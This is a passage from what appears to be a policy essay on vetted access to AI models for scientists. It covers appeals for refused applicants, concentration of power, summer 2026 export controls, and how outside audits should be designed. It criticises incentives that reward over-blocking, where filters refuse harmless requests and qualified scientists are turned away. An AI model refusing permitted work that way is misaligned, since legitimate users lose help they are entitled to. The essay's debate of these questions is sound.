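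Appeals need not take much staff time. If 10,000 scientists applied in a year, the company refused a tenth of them, and a quarter of those appealed, there would be 250 appeals. At two hours each, they would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. A large AI company could easily spare that much time. An academic group with one biological tool would have far fewer applicants but might have nobody available to review appeals, so several groups could share a panel.

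Neither the White House accord nor the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models gives a refused scientist this right. All four layers of the accord concern whether a company controls its models well enough, not whether it treats applicants fairly.

### Concentrated power and outside audits

Vetted access also leaves the strongest abilities with AI companies, governments and the organisations they approve. This concentration has become a more serious objection since Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November. A company's staff can keep using a model that the public cannot use, so outsiders may get less warning of what AI can do. If a model is too dangerous to release, regulators should ask what limits apply inside the company.

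The export controls of summer 2026 showed how abruptly a government can restrict access to AI. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were Americans, so it had to cut off everyone. Identity checks might have allowed a narrower response, but they would also give officials an easy way to exclude particular groups. Requiring such orders to have clear legal grounds, a deadline and court review would reduce that danger.

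Wider access would not spread power evenly, because the largest models are expensive to run and an AI company can run far more copies of one than a university can. People who mainly fear concentrated power therefore have reason to worry about who owns the computing hardware, as well as who is allowed to ask a model about viruses.

Outside audits are the main check that the six companies have accepted, but the companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. What auditors measure matters just as much. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls are working. If they count only the dangers that the controls miss, a company can most easily satisfy them by blocking more.

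A better audit would also count the harmless requests a filter blocks and the qualified scientists a programme refuses. It would check how the company's own staff use versions of the model that lack the public safeguards. The auditor could publish the overall rates and give the details only to a regulator, so scientists could see how a restriction affects them without attackers learning where it is weakest.
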